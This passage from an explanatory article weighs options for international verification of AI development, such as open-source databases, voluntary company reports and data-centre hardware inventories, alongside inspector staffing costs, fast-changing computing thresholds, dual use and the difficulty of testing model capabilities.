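Krawec rates a database of open-source information as the most feasible option. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media, and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. A public database for AI could also cover patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without any government's permission, and it would be especially useful to countries with small intelligence services.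 It would miss anything that nobody had made public.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, and AI companies already publish reports on their models' abilities and risks. The companies could also report their computing use or the results of outside audits. But they choose what to reveal, so the reports would be most useful for checking against other sources.

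A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre is technically simple, but it gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one and keep it confidential. If a treaty created such a body, collecting inventories could become one of its most routine tasks.

### Staff, speed and dual use

A new inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years.

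Higher pay could solve part of this problem. Paying 200 specialists $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, or 2 per cent of the price of one $10 billion data centre. Many inspectors would not need such rare skills, because counting chips and checking seals is closer to traditional inspection work. But member governments might object to paying some staff ten times as much as others. Security rules could also make recruitment harder. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who see very sensitive models might have to stay away from AI companies and governments for years afterwards, which would mean a large loss of income for a well-paid engineer.

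AI also changes faster than treaties do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A computing threshold could be out of date before negotiators agree on it.

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than asking 190 parliaments, but their countries would have to accept rules they had not voted for. Harack and colleagues offer a partial alternative in which inspectors could check compliance with a new rule by running new software on the computing records described earlier.

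Andersson Sundén and colleagues' other objection is dual use. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. This contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical inspectors also visit many ordinary factories, and the IAEA mainly checks material that has peaceful uses. Both handle dual use by comparing quantities and activities with what a state has declared, and inspectors could do the same for computing.

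Inspectors could not easily decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit models' abilities than their use of computing, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their proposed technical body would therefore test models from permitted training runs and lower the thresholds if those models turned out to be too capable. Competent inspectors may well disagree about what a test result means, even though they should agree on the number of chips in a building. In a large treaty, their governments would probably disagree about test results too.
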